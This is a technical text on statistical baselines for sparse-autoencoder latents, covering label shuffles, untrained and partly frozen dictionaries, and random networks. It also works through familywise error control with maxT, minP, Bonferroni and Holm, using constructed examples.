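Label permutation matches the definition of the chance floor most directly. It leaves every activation in place, so rare latents stay rare and latents that fire together still do. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied it to a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They scored each latent by the difference in its mean activation between philosophical answers to introspective questions and answers to practical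 requests such as recipes. They then reassigned the answers to the two groups at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. The largest difference averaged 1.43 across the shuffles and never reached the 31.55 found with the real grouping.

This is strong evidence that something in the dictionary separates the two groups. But it doesn't give a p-value for the latent that the researchers rank first and then steer, because the null distribution is for the largest raw difference, and they rank latents by a different score that puts a different latent first.

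Some random controls from the SAE literature don't suit best-latent scores. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) tests reconstruction by renumbering the latents, so that each activation multiplies the wrong direction. This makes reconstruction much worse, but it would not change a best-latent score, because the best is still chosen from the same set of scores. Another common control is a single random direction with the same covariance as the activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that this control tests whether any typical direction would produce the effect, while shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce it without real labels. A fair comparison with the best of 65,536 latents needs 65,536 random directions rather than one, which is roughly what an untrained dictionary provides.

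An untrained dictionary nevertheless measures a different kind of luck from shuffled labels. Suppose that activations vary equally in all $d$ directions and that the concept corresponds to one of them. With unlimited data, the correlation between a latent's direction and the concept would be the cosine of the angle between them. For a random direction this cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Scoring on $n$ texts adds sampling noise of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total is

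$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With shuffled labels, only the second term remains. The constructed table below uses 65,536 latents, $d = 2{,}304$ and the Gaussian approximation, and leaves out the effect of the activation function.

| Labelled texts | Best score with shuffled labels | Best score of an untrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.099 |
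| Unlimited | 0 | 0.089 |

Using more texts brings the first floor down to zero but not the second, because some random directions point slightly towards the concept and will score above zero on new texts too. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random latent can pick up a concept even more easily if it lies along the directions with the most variance. Both floors rise with width at the rate derived in the previous section.

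### Untrained dictionaries at six widths

Klotz and colleagues measured the untrained floor across widths. They used image embeddings from two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and labels from two datasets. CUB contains bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 object categories. They trained four SAE designs, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, at six widths from 128 to 4,096. BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a batch instead of for each image, Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

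The best untrained latent's score rose steadily with width even though the typical latent gets worse, so exceptional latents must account for the rise. An average CUB image has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so a typical attribute occurs in about a tenth of the images. If an unrelated latent fires on a share $q$ of images and the attribute occurs in a share $p$, the latent's expected F1 is about $2pq/(p+q)$. This is 0.14 at width 128, where the average latent fires on 25% of images, and 0.014 at width 4,096, where it fires on 0.8%.

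To compensate, Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score at the same width:

$$\Delta\mathrm{MatchScore} = \mathrm{MatchScore} - F_{1,\mathrm{rng}}$$

Here MatchScore is the average F1 over attributes, and $F_{1,\mathrm{rng}}$ is the same average for an SAE with random weights under the same matching rule. A later section covers whether subtraction is the right correction. The baseline also may not fit every design. The plotted untrained scores come from a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, but a JumpReLU SAE can have a different number active, and F1 depends on how often latents fire.

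After the subtraction, the widest dictionary is often not the best. The table gives the results for CLIP embeddings. Its last two columns describe a second test, which uses edited images.

| Design | Best width for matching, CUB | Matching on COCO as width grows | Edited images, CUB | Edited images, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Level or rising | Follows matching | Falls at large widths |
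| Matryoshka | 256 | Level or rising | Follows matching | Best at 2,048 |
| TopK | 2,048 | Rises, then levels off | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at large widths |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Levels off near 2,048 | Roughly level | Falls only at 4,096 |

The matching results are mostly for small groups of latents. When Klotz and colleagues matched each attribute to a single latent, JumpReLU's corrected score on CUB fell slowly with width instead of rising. With DINOv2 embeddings of CUB, the scores for BatchTopK and Matryoshka again peaked at widths of 512 and 256. These peaks may have a cause other than chance. On CUB, the reconstruction error of both on test images grew with width, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to a small dataset.

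The test with edited images asks whether a matched latent responds to the attribute itself. An image-editing model changed one thing in each picture, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street. After filtering, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the latents matched to the added attribute switched on, and whether those matched to the removed attribute switched off:

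$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the latents matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. A latent's activity counts as 0 or 1. The scenes involve only removals, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is zero there. A latent that matched an attribute by chance is unlikely to respond to the edit, and untrained SAEs and random activations did score near zero.

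This test can also expose latents that beat chance for the wrong reason. The strongest examples for one latent that matched "sports ball" were four tennis pictures, not all of which showed a ball. Such a latent is truly correlated with the label, so it would still score above any shuffled-label baseline. On the COCO scenes, dictionaries whose single latents matched better tended to do slightly worse on the edited images. The declines at large widths were much smaller with DINOv2 embeddings than with CLIP, so they depend on the vision model as well as the width.

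Klotz and colleagues also used untrained SAEs to check other metrics. A monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a latent, hardly differed between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations. A score for how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings was higher for untrained SAEs than for trained ones. Neither metric is therefore much use for showing that an SAE learned anything in training.

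### Dictionaries that are half random

An untrained dictionary is a weak baseline in one respect, because it has not adapted to the activations at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger baselines by training SAEs with one part fixed or constrained. Their main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of text. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder is trained. The frozen-encoder version trains only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the soft-frozen decoder version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

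The table shows their results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one selected latent, averaged over concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing measures whether replacing latents can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

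| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder reaches 0.69 against 0.72 for full training, which is 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues infer that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. The result fits this explanation but does not isolate the effect of size, because all four dictionaries have the same width. More importantly, single-latent probing uses only the activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder is still trained when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant comparison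 for a best-latent score. It reaches 62% of the trained advantage, which is still a lot for activations that come from random projections.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. The researchers calculate that an arbitrary concept direction has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. But a latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still acquire a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, while the best cosine that 73,728 random directions would reach by chance in 2,304 dimensions is only about 0.09. Training can therefore turn these latents much further towards real structure than chance alone would place them.

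A partly trained baseline is a stricter comparison than pure chance because its score includes the luck of a long search, the information that any projection of the activations carries, and whatever the unfrozen half learned. If a fully trained dictionary beats this baseline, training the frozen part mattered. If it only ties, it may still contain excellent latents for the concept, which a comparison with shuffled labels would confirm, but training the frozen part was not necessary for the score.

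The evidence for a tie is mixed. The 0.69 is the score of the best of five frozen variants, so it is a maximum and slightly overstates the baselines' performance. Its difference from 0.72 was not statistically significant, but with three training runs per variant, the test could detect only fairly large differences. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained dictionaries scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent probing. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK scored 0.81, against 0.76 for its best frozen version.

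Freezing part of an SAE can also change how many latents fire. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on image models with a penalty on activation rather than a fixed L0. On one layer of DINOv2, an average of 552 latents were active with a trained decoder and 1,177 with a frozen random one. On SigLIP, another image model, the averages were 223 and 929. Because the chance floor depends on firing rates, a frozen baseline like this would have a different floor from the trained SAE even at equal width. Setting L0 directly avoids this problem.

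### Chance alignment when the answer is known

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated data by adding about 20 of them at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on the result. The recovery of a true feature $f_i$ is the best cosine that any decoder direction $w_j$ achieves with it:

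$$\mathrm{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j\, \cos(f_i, w_j)$$

Recovery is a best-latent score, so even a dictionary that had learned nothing would score above zero. The cosine between random unit vectors in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The expected maximum of 3,200 independent Gaussian scores is about 3.57 standard deviations, or 0.36. The exact cosine distribution has a slightly thinner tail, so a dictionary of 3,200 random latents would have an average recovery of 0.35. With a million latents, it would be 0.46.

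The researchers count a feature as recovered only if its best cosine exceeds 0.8. A standard bound puts the probability that two random directions are this close at no more than $e^{-100 \times 0.8^2/2}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$. There are 10.24 million pairs of features and latents, so the expected number of chance recoveries is at most about $10^{-7}$. Cosines this high are so rare in 100 dimensions that no realistic increase in width would make chance recoveries likely. Some synthetic tests instead report average recovery, which chance can still raise as width increases.

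Chance therefore cannot explain even the three features out of 3,200 that a BatchTopK dictionary recovered when all features were equally common. That dictionary reconstructed the data well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the true directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, mostly the most common ones.

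### Networks that have learned nothing

All the nulls so far leave the underlying network intact. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead and trained ordinary SAEs on it. They compared several versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced every weight with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before any training. As a further control, they kept the trained network but fed it fresh random noise for every token, so that even repeated words had unrelated inputs.

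Each SAE was judged by how well a language model could describe its latents and then use the descriptions to identify where they fire. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. Only the noise-fed control scored no better than guessing. The scores came from 100 randomly selected latents per SAE, so picking the best latent cannot explain why the random networks scored so well.

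The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about its input. Latents from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, whereas in the trained network they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Because individual words can identify a text as French, an SAE on a random network might well have a good latent for French. That latent's score would really be better than the score on shuffled labels, but it wouldn't show what the network had learned. Board states are a more demanding concept, since no single move is enough to identify them. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on board-game models, in which SAEs found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

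Li's study includes an intermediate version of this null: SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. The Gaussian data keeps the strong and weak directions of the activation space but has no sparse structure. On SigLIP, these SAEs left 10.6% of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on the real activations. An SAE can therefore learn to reconstruct this layer almost as well from its covariance alone.

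### Shuffling whole documents

A label shuffle is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every rearrangement of them is as probable as the real one. Token labels usually aren't exchangeable, because tokens in one document share a topic, an author and a language, so a latent that fires on one is more likely to fire on the others. If the label also belongs to the whole document, 200 tokens from one French recipe provide much less evidence than 200 independent tokens would.

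For documents with $m$ tokens each, in which any two tokens have activations with correlation $\rho$, the effective number of tokens is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The constructed table below applies this to 50 documents of 200 tokens each and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, again with the Gaussian approximation.

| Correlation $\rho$ within a document | Effective number of tokens | Floor from shuffling single tokens | Actual chance floor |
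|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 | 3,344 | 0.043 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 478 | 0.043 | 0.20 |

Shuffling single tokens breaks up the documents, so it produces the floor for 10,000 independent tokens in every row. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the best unrelated latent scores more than four times that floor, so practically every search would yield a false discovery. Moving labels between whole documents avoids this. If labels vary from token to token, a document's whole sequence of labels has to move together to another document of the same length.

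Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's null probably understates the noise. They generated 100 answers to each of 40 prompts and shuffled the answers individually, although answers to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other. If all 100 answers to a prompt had identical activations, the noise would be about ten times as large as the shuffle implies, and the average null maximum would rise from 1.43 to roughly 14. Their observed difference of 31.55 is still well above that. A latent with a difference of 5 would also exceed the published null, but might not exceed one made by shuffling whole prompts.

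*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) contains a more extreme case of dependence. In the part of the data that the researchers used to link latents to tokens, the token "send" from the surname "Townsend" occurs 140 times in 47 sequences. These occurrences look like many separate confirmations of a latent for the token, but they all come from one article. The token doesn't occur in the data reserved for the next test, so the researchers could not test any of the 118 selected latents linked to it.

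Even a shuffle of whole documents can set the floor too low if the labelled groups also differ in some other way, such as length. Suppose a sample has 100 long texts, 80 of them French, and 100 short texts, 20 of them French. A latent that fires on every long text and no short one has a correlation of 0.6 with French. An unrestricted shuffle gives a floor of about 0.30 for 65,536 latents, so this latent appears to detect French when it only detects length. If the shuffle instead swaps labels only among texts of similar length, there are always 80 French texts among the long ones, and the length detector scores 0.6 every time. To exceed this floor, a latent must separate French from other texts of similar length.

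The same method works for topic or source. Wide strata leave some confounding, while narrow ones may contain only one kind of label, in which case shuffling the labels changes nothing. A similar tradeoff arises in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which estimates the effects of latents within strata of prompts. It requires at least three prompts per stratum and gives larger strata more weight when pooling the results.

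### Latents that beat a null and fail a later test

Random latents with the same firing rate as the winning latent are a useful baseline when researchers measure something that played no part in the selection, usually the effect of removing or changing the latent. Matching the firing rate matters because removing a very active latent tends to disturb the model whatever the latent represents. Unlike the other nulls, this baseline can't be used to judge the score that selected the winner, because the winner was chosen for scoring highest among thousands of latents.

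*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses such a control on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had identified 26 latents associated with the model correcting itself while being steered. Switching these off reduced the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random latents with similar firing rates and activation sizes gave a rate of 4.2%. The contrast is in the expected direction, but with only three random sets, the chosen set would produce the largest drop a quarter of the time even if it were no different from them.

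Comparison with matched controls can rule out most apparent discoveries. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examines a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The usual procedure found five families of concepts that recurred across training runs. Changing the latent affected the forecast more than changing random latents did for only one family, which concerns how an option's strike price relates to the market price. Its effect was 4.49 times the baseline. The SAE's activations still predicted several of the concepts that failed this test on held-out data, so the network seems to encode them without using them much.

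*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* takes language-model latents through both stages. The researchers trained four TopK dictionaries with 6,144 or 8,192 latents on Pythia models. They linked each latent to the next token most enriched among its activations, where enrichment is

$$\frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{latent fires})}{P(\text{token})}$$

This score has the weakness with rare events described in the previous section. If a latent fires on every occurrence of a token, the score depends only on how rarely the latent fires overall, even if the token occurred only a few times. The first list of highly selective latents contained tokens that occurred between 3 and 29 times. The revised criteria required at least 60 occurrences and an enrichment above 4.

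The researchers tested this rule on 16 null candidates, four for each dictionary: a random direction, a real latent's direction with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with added noise, and a latent that almost never fires. None had an enrichment above 1.2, so all failed. The researchers concede that the test was easy, since even the noisy copies lost almost all of the original latents' enrichment, which ranged from 137 to 187. The test also didn't account for the later selection of the 150 most enriched latents from thousands. Each null was a single candidate, but a null for that selection would have to search thousands of candidates too.

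The second stage removes each selected latent's contribution and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. If $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss where the linked token comes next and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the increase elsewhere, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\big[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\big]}$$

A latent passes if $S$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. The researchers chose latents on one part of the data and ran this test on another. Of 600 selected latents, 405 had enough occurrences and a control with a similar firing rate and activation size. Of the selected latents, 45% passed, compared with only 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment therefore identified something real, but more than half of the selected latents did not show the specific effect that their link to a token would suggest.

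The removal test can miss real effects. To measure how often it does, the researchers removed directions that they had calculated should influence the token. The test detected 90% of these in the two dictionaries on the smaller Pythia model, where 40% of the selected latents and none of the controls passed. In one of the dictionaries on the larger model, removing such a direction had the wrong relative effect 93% of the time, so a latent's failure in that dictionary is hard to interpret. The researchers also ran the opposite test, activating each latent where it is normally silent. This test supported 65% of the 405 latents, including many that had failed the removal test. Another 30% failed both tests.

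## Testing the best latent with permutations

The chance floor is an average, and more than 40% of null searches score above it. To decide whether a particular latent beats chance, a researcher needs a higher cut-off that null searches seldom reach.

### The familywise error rate

Suppose a researcher scores all $N$ latents against a concept and declares some of them positive, meaning linked to the concept. If $V$ is the number of null latents among those declared positive, the familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one such mistake:

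$$\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \ge 1)$$

Testing each latent separately at the 5% level would produce about 819 false positives on average in a dictionary of 16,384 null latents.

Weak control keeps the FWER below a chosen level $\alpha$ when every latent is null. Strong control keeps it below $\alpha$ whichever latents are null, as Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing*. Weak control is enough to decide whether a dictionary contains any latent for French. Identifying those latents, perhaps to steer with them, requires strong control, because weak control doesn't limit the chance of false positives once even one latent is not null.

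If all latents are tested against the same cut-off, at least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest-scoring null latent passes it. Controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) therefore requires knowing the upper tail of the null maximum's distribution. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, uses this relationship to set its thresholds.

The simplest methods use p-values. Bonferroni's method declares latent $j$ positive if $p_j \le \alpha/N$. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so with $N_0$ null latents the FWER is at most $N_0\,\alpha/N$, however the latents depend on each other. Šidák's method uses the slightly higher threshold $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$, which is exact for independent tests but too lenient under some kinds of dependence.

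Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This gives strong control. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all $N_0$ null p-values are above $\alpha/N_0$. In that case, when the procedure reaches its first null latent, it has rejected at most $N-N_0$ others, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/N_0$ and the procedure stops without rejecting the null latent.

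The table gives the thresholds for $\alpha = 0.05$. The last column converts Bonferroni's threshold to a correlation with the Gaussian approximation.

| Width $N$ | Bonferroni | Šidák | Holm, after 100 positives | Correlation needed on 400 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.13 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.07 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.23 |
| 1,048,576 | $4.77 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.89 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.77 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.27 |

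Holm's method never yields fewer positives than Bonferroni's, but the gain is large only when a large share of the null hypotheses are false. If 100 of 16,384 latents are really related to a concept, Holm's method loosens the threshold by 0.6%.

All three methods depend on accurate p-values far out in the tail, where the Gaussian formula is least reliable. Shuffling labels can replace the formula, but with $B$ shuffles the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Getting below Bonferroni's threshold would take about 328,000 shuffles at the smaller width and 21 million at the larger.

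### The maxT algorithm

Westfall and Young proposed a permutation test in 1993 that needs far fewer shuffles. It is called maxT because it uses the null distribution of the largest test statistic. For SAE latents, it works as follows.

1. Compute the score $s_j$ of every latent with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels once, moving whole documents where tokens depend on each other, and recompute all $N$ scores with these same shuffled labels.
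3. Record the largest of them, $M^{(b)}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ recorded maxima.
5. Give each latent the adjusted p-value

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M^{(b)} \ge s_j\}}{B+1}$$

The researcher declares a latent positive if $\tilde p_j \le \alpha$. If the original search also maximised over something else, such as nine thresholds per latent, step 2 must do the same. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* uses a closely related test in this way to correct for trying several analyses of the same data.

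The added 1 counts the real labelling. Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026) point out in *permApprox* that an exact permutation p-value covers all possible labellings, including the real one, so it can never be zero. If no latent is linked to the concept, the real labelling is equivalent to another shuffle, so its maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ maxima (ties aside) and lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. A test at $\alpha = 0.05$ needs at least 19 shuffles, whatever the width. In the Qwen experiment of the previous section, none of 200 shuffles reached the observed largest difference, which gives an adjusted p-value of 1/201, or 0.005.

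The algorithm above is the single-step version. Its cut-off is slightly too high if some latents are real, because their shuffled scores still count towards the maxima. The step-down version removes the latents already declared positive, recomputes each maximum over the rest, and tests again until it finds nothing new. If $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(N)}$ are the real scores in order, and $s^{(b)}_{(l)}$ is the score of the $l$-th latent in that order under shuffle $b$, the adjusted p-values are

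$$\tilde p_{(k)} = \max_{i \le k}\; \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_{l \ge i} s^{(b)}_{(l)} \ge s_{(i)}\}}{B+1}$$

The outer maximum prevents a latent from getting a smaller p-value than one that scored higher. Single-step maxT is to step-down maxT as Bonferroni's method is to Holm's.

### A case with six texts and four latents

The following constructed example is small enough to check by hand. Three of six texts are French, and each latent's activations on the six texts are 0 to 5 in some order. A latent's score is its total activation on the French texts, which ranks labellings in the same order as the difference in means.

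| Text | Language | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | French | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| C | French | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | Other | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E | Other | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| F | Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 12 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

There are only 20 ways to label three of the six texts as French, so we can list them all instead of shuffling at random. One is the real labelling and $B = 19$. In 16 of the 20, no latent scores above 10. These are the other four:

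| Texts labelled French | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Maximum | Maximum of latents 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (real) | 12 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| A, B, D | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| A, B, E | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| A, D, E | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The maximum reaches 12 in three labellings, so latents 1 and 2 have an adjusted p-value of 3/20, or 0.15. It reaches 11 in four, so latent 3 has an adjusted p-value of 0.20. With only 20 labellings, no p-value can fall below 0.05, so this example uses $\alpha = 0.15$. Latents 1 and 2 then pass under single-step maxT. The step-down version removes them and uses the last column, where only three labellings reach 11, so latent 3's adjusted p-value drops to 0.15 and it passes too.

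| Latent | Unadjusted p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Single-step maxT | Step-down maxT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods find nothing at this level.

### Shuffling all latents together

Latents 1 and 2 are near-copies and both reach 12 on the same labelling, so together they add only one labelling on which a 12 occurs. The maxT test accounts for this overlap because it applies the same shuffled labels to every latent. If we shuffled the labels separately for each latent, the four would reach 12 independently, and the chance of at least one 12 would be $1 - 0.95^4$, or 0.185. Latents 1 and 2 would then fail at the 0.15 level.

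The same holds in larger dictionaries. Joint shuffling preserves the correlations between latents' scores, so positive correlations lower the null maxima and therefore the cut-off. This removes the need to estimate an effective number of latents.

Hemerik compares the methods on real data, the activity of 4,088 genes in 71 samples of bacteria that produce vitamin B2. At $\alpha = 0.05$, Bonferroni's and Holm's methods each linked 53 genes to the production rate and maxT linked 74. Some of maxT's gain may come from its use of permutations, since Hemerik used parametric correlation tests for Bonferroni and Holm.

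*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) considers tests that fall into independent blocks, with few real effects and no very large blocks. As the number of tests grows, the permutation test's cut-off approaches the best common p-value threshold one could choose knowing the true dependence between the tests. Under these conditions, another method that uses a common threshold could gain little over the permutation test when there are many tests.

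For SAE latents, though, maxT may lower the required correlation only slightly. In the earlier example of 16,384 distinct latents in four copies each, the required correlation on 400 texts falls from 0.24 to 0.23, which matters only for borderline latents. The larger practical advantage is that a thousand shuffles are enough.

### The condition for strong control

Shuffling makes every latent null at once, including those actually linked to the concept, so it gives weak control. For strong control, Westfall and Young required subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the null latents' scores is the same whether or not the other latents are linked to the concept. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

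Hemerik's proof uses a similar condition, that shuffling the labels does not change the joint distribution of the null latents' scores across shuffles. Under this condition, the highest real score among the null latents is no higher than the cut-off computed from those latents alone, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The actual cut-off is at least as high because it comes from maxima over a larger set.

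Correlations and F1 scores meet the condition if the labels are independent of all the null latents taken together, because each score depends only on the labels and one latent's activations. The condition can fail when a latent's score depends on other latents, for example when researchers build a group one latent at a time and score each candidate by what it adds to the group.

Independence is also a strict null hypothesis, because even a very weak association violates it. With 100,000 texts and a million latents, a correlation of about 0.017 is significant, and a slight difference in topic between the French texts and the others could produce that. A latent can therefore have a tiny adjusted p-value and still be useless for detecting French.

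### When latents have different null distributions

The maxT test compares all latents with one cut-off, which is fair only if their null scores have similar distributions. *Max-Rank* (2023) describes maxT as sensitive to scale for this reason. The test still controls the FWER when scales differ, but it has much less power to detect latents with small null scores.

Suppose the score is a raw difference in mean activation. In a hypothetical dictionary of 16,384 latents, 100 have null scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rest have null scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 100 high-variance latents set the cut-off at about 1.6. A low-variance latent would have to score about 33 of its own standard deviations to pass, although 4.5 would be enough if all the latents had low variance.

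Standardising the scores fixes this. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of latent $j$'s score over the real and shuffled labellings, the researcher runs maxT on

$$t_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

This also helps with F1, whose null mean depends on how often a latent fires. In the first section's example, the latent active on every text would score 0.33 under every shuffle, so no latent with a raw F1 below 0.33 could pass.

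Standardising does nothing for correlations, which already have the same null standard deviation for every latent. Rare latents still dominate the maxima because their tails are heavier. The remedy is to put each latent on the scale of its own p-value. The minimum-p test, or minP, replaces $s_j$ by $p_j$, the probability that shuffled labels would give latent $j$ a score at least as high as its real one. It then uses the smallest p-value in each shuffle:

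$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \min_{l}\, p_l^{(b)} \le p_j\}}{B+1}$$

In another constructed example, ten of 100 texts are French, 3,000 latents each fire on four texts, and 1,000 each fire on ten, all independently. One of the latents that fire on ten texts fires on six French ones, which gives a correlation of 0.56. If the labels are shuffled, a given latent of this kind has a correlation at least this high with probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. A latent that fires on four texts has a higher correlation, 0.61, if all four are French, but this is more likely to happen by chance, with probability $5.4 \times 10^{-5}$.

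Under maxT, all 3,000 of the rarer latents can beat 0.56, and the adjusted p-value of the latent with six French texts is about 0.18. Under minP, the rarer latents cannot beat that latent, because even a perfect result gives them a p-value above $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The latent's adjusted p-value is then about 0.03, so it is significant under minP but not under maxT.

The drawback of minP is that it needs a precise p-value for every latent under every shuffle. If these p-values come from 999 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.001. Among 16,384 independent latents, about 16 will reach that value in each shuffle, so the minimum is almost always 0.001 and no latent can be significant. Avoiding this takes as many shuffles as the Bonferroni correction.

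For latents that are either on or off, Fisher's exact test uses a formula that counts labellings to compute the permutation p-value without any shuffling, and Meinshausen and colleagues list it among the tests their theory covers. A researcher can then run minP with a thousand shuffles. For graded activations without such a formula, standardised maxT is the practical choice, preferably after leaving out latents that fire on fewer than some minimum share of the labelled texts. The researcher must choose that minimum without looking at the labels.

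### Estimating small p-values from few shuffles

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 0.001. That is low enough for one concept, but not for the 61 tasks that Gao and colleagues used, because a Bonferroni correction across them would require a p-value below about 0.0008. Running more shuffles would allow smaller p-values, as would fitting an extreme value distribution to the recorded $M^{(b)}$, which are maxima.

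The simplest approach fits a Gumbel distribution to all of them. If the permuted maxima have mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$, the fitted scale is $\beta = v\sqrt{6}/\pi$, the location is $\mu = m - 0.577\beta$, and

$$P(M \ge s) \approx 1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta}\big)$$

For 65,536 independent Gaussian null scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the fitted Gumbel distribution assigns a p-value of about 0.0002 to a best score of $6\sigma$, while the true value is 0.00006. The test is conservative here because the maximum of Gaussian scores has a thinner upper tail than its Gumbel limit.

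A generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible because a shape parameter $\xi$ lets the tail be thinner or heavier. The researcher picks a high threshold $u$, counts the $k$ maxima above it, and fits the distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

$$P(M \ge s) \approx \frac{k}{B}\left(1 + \frac{\xi (s-u)}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

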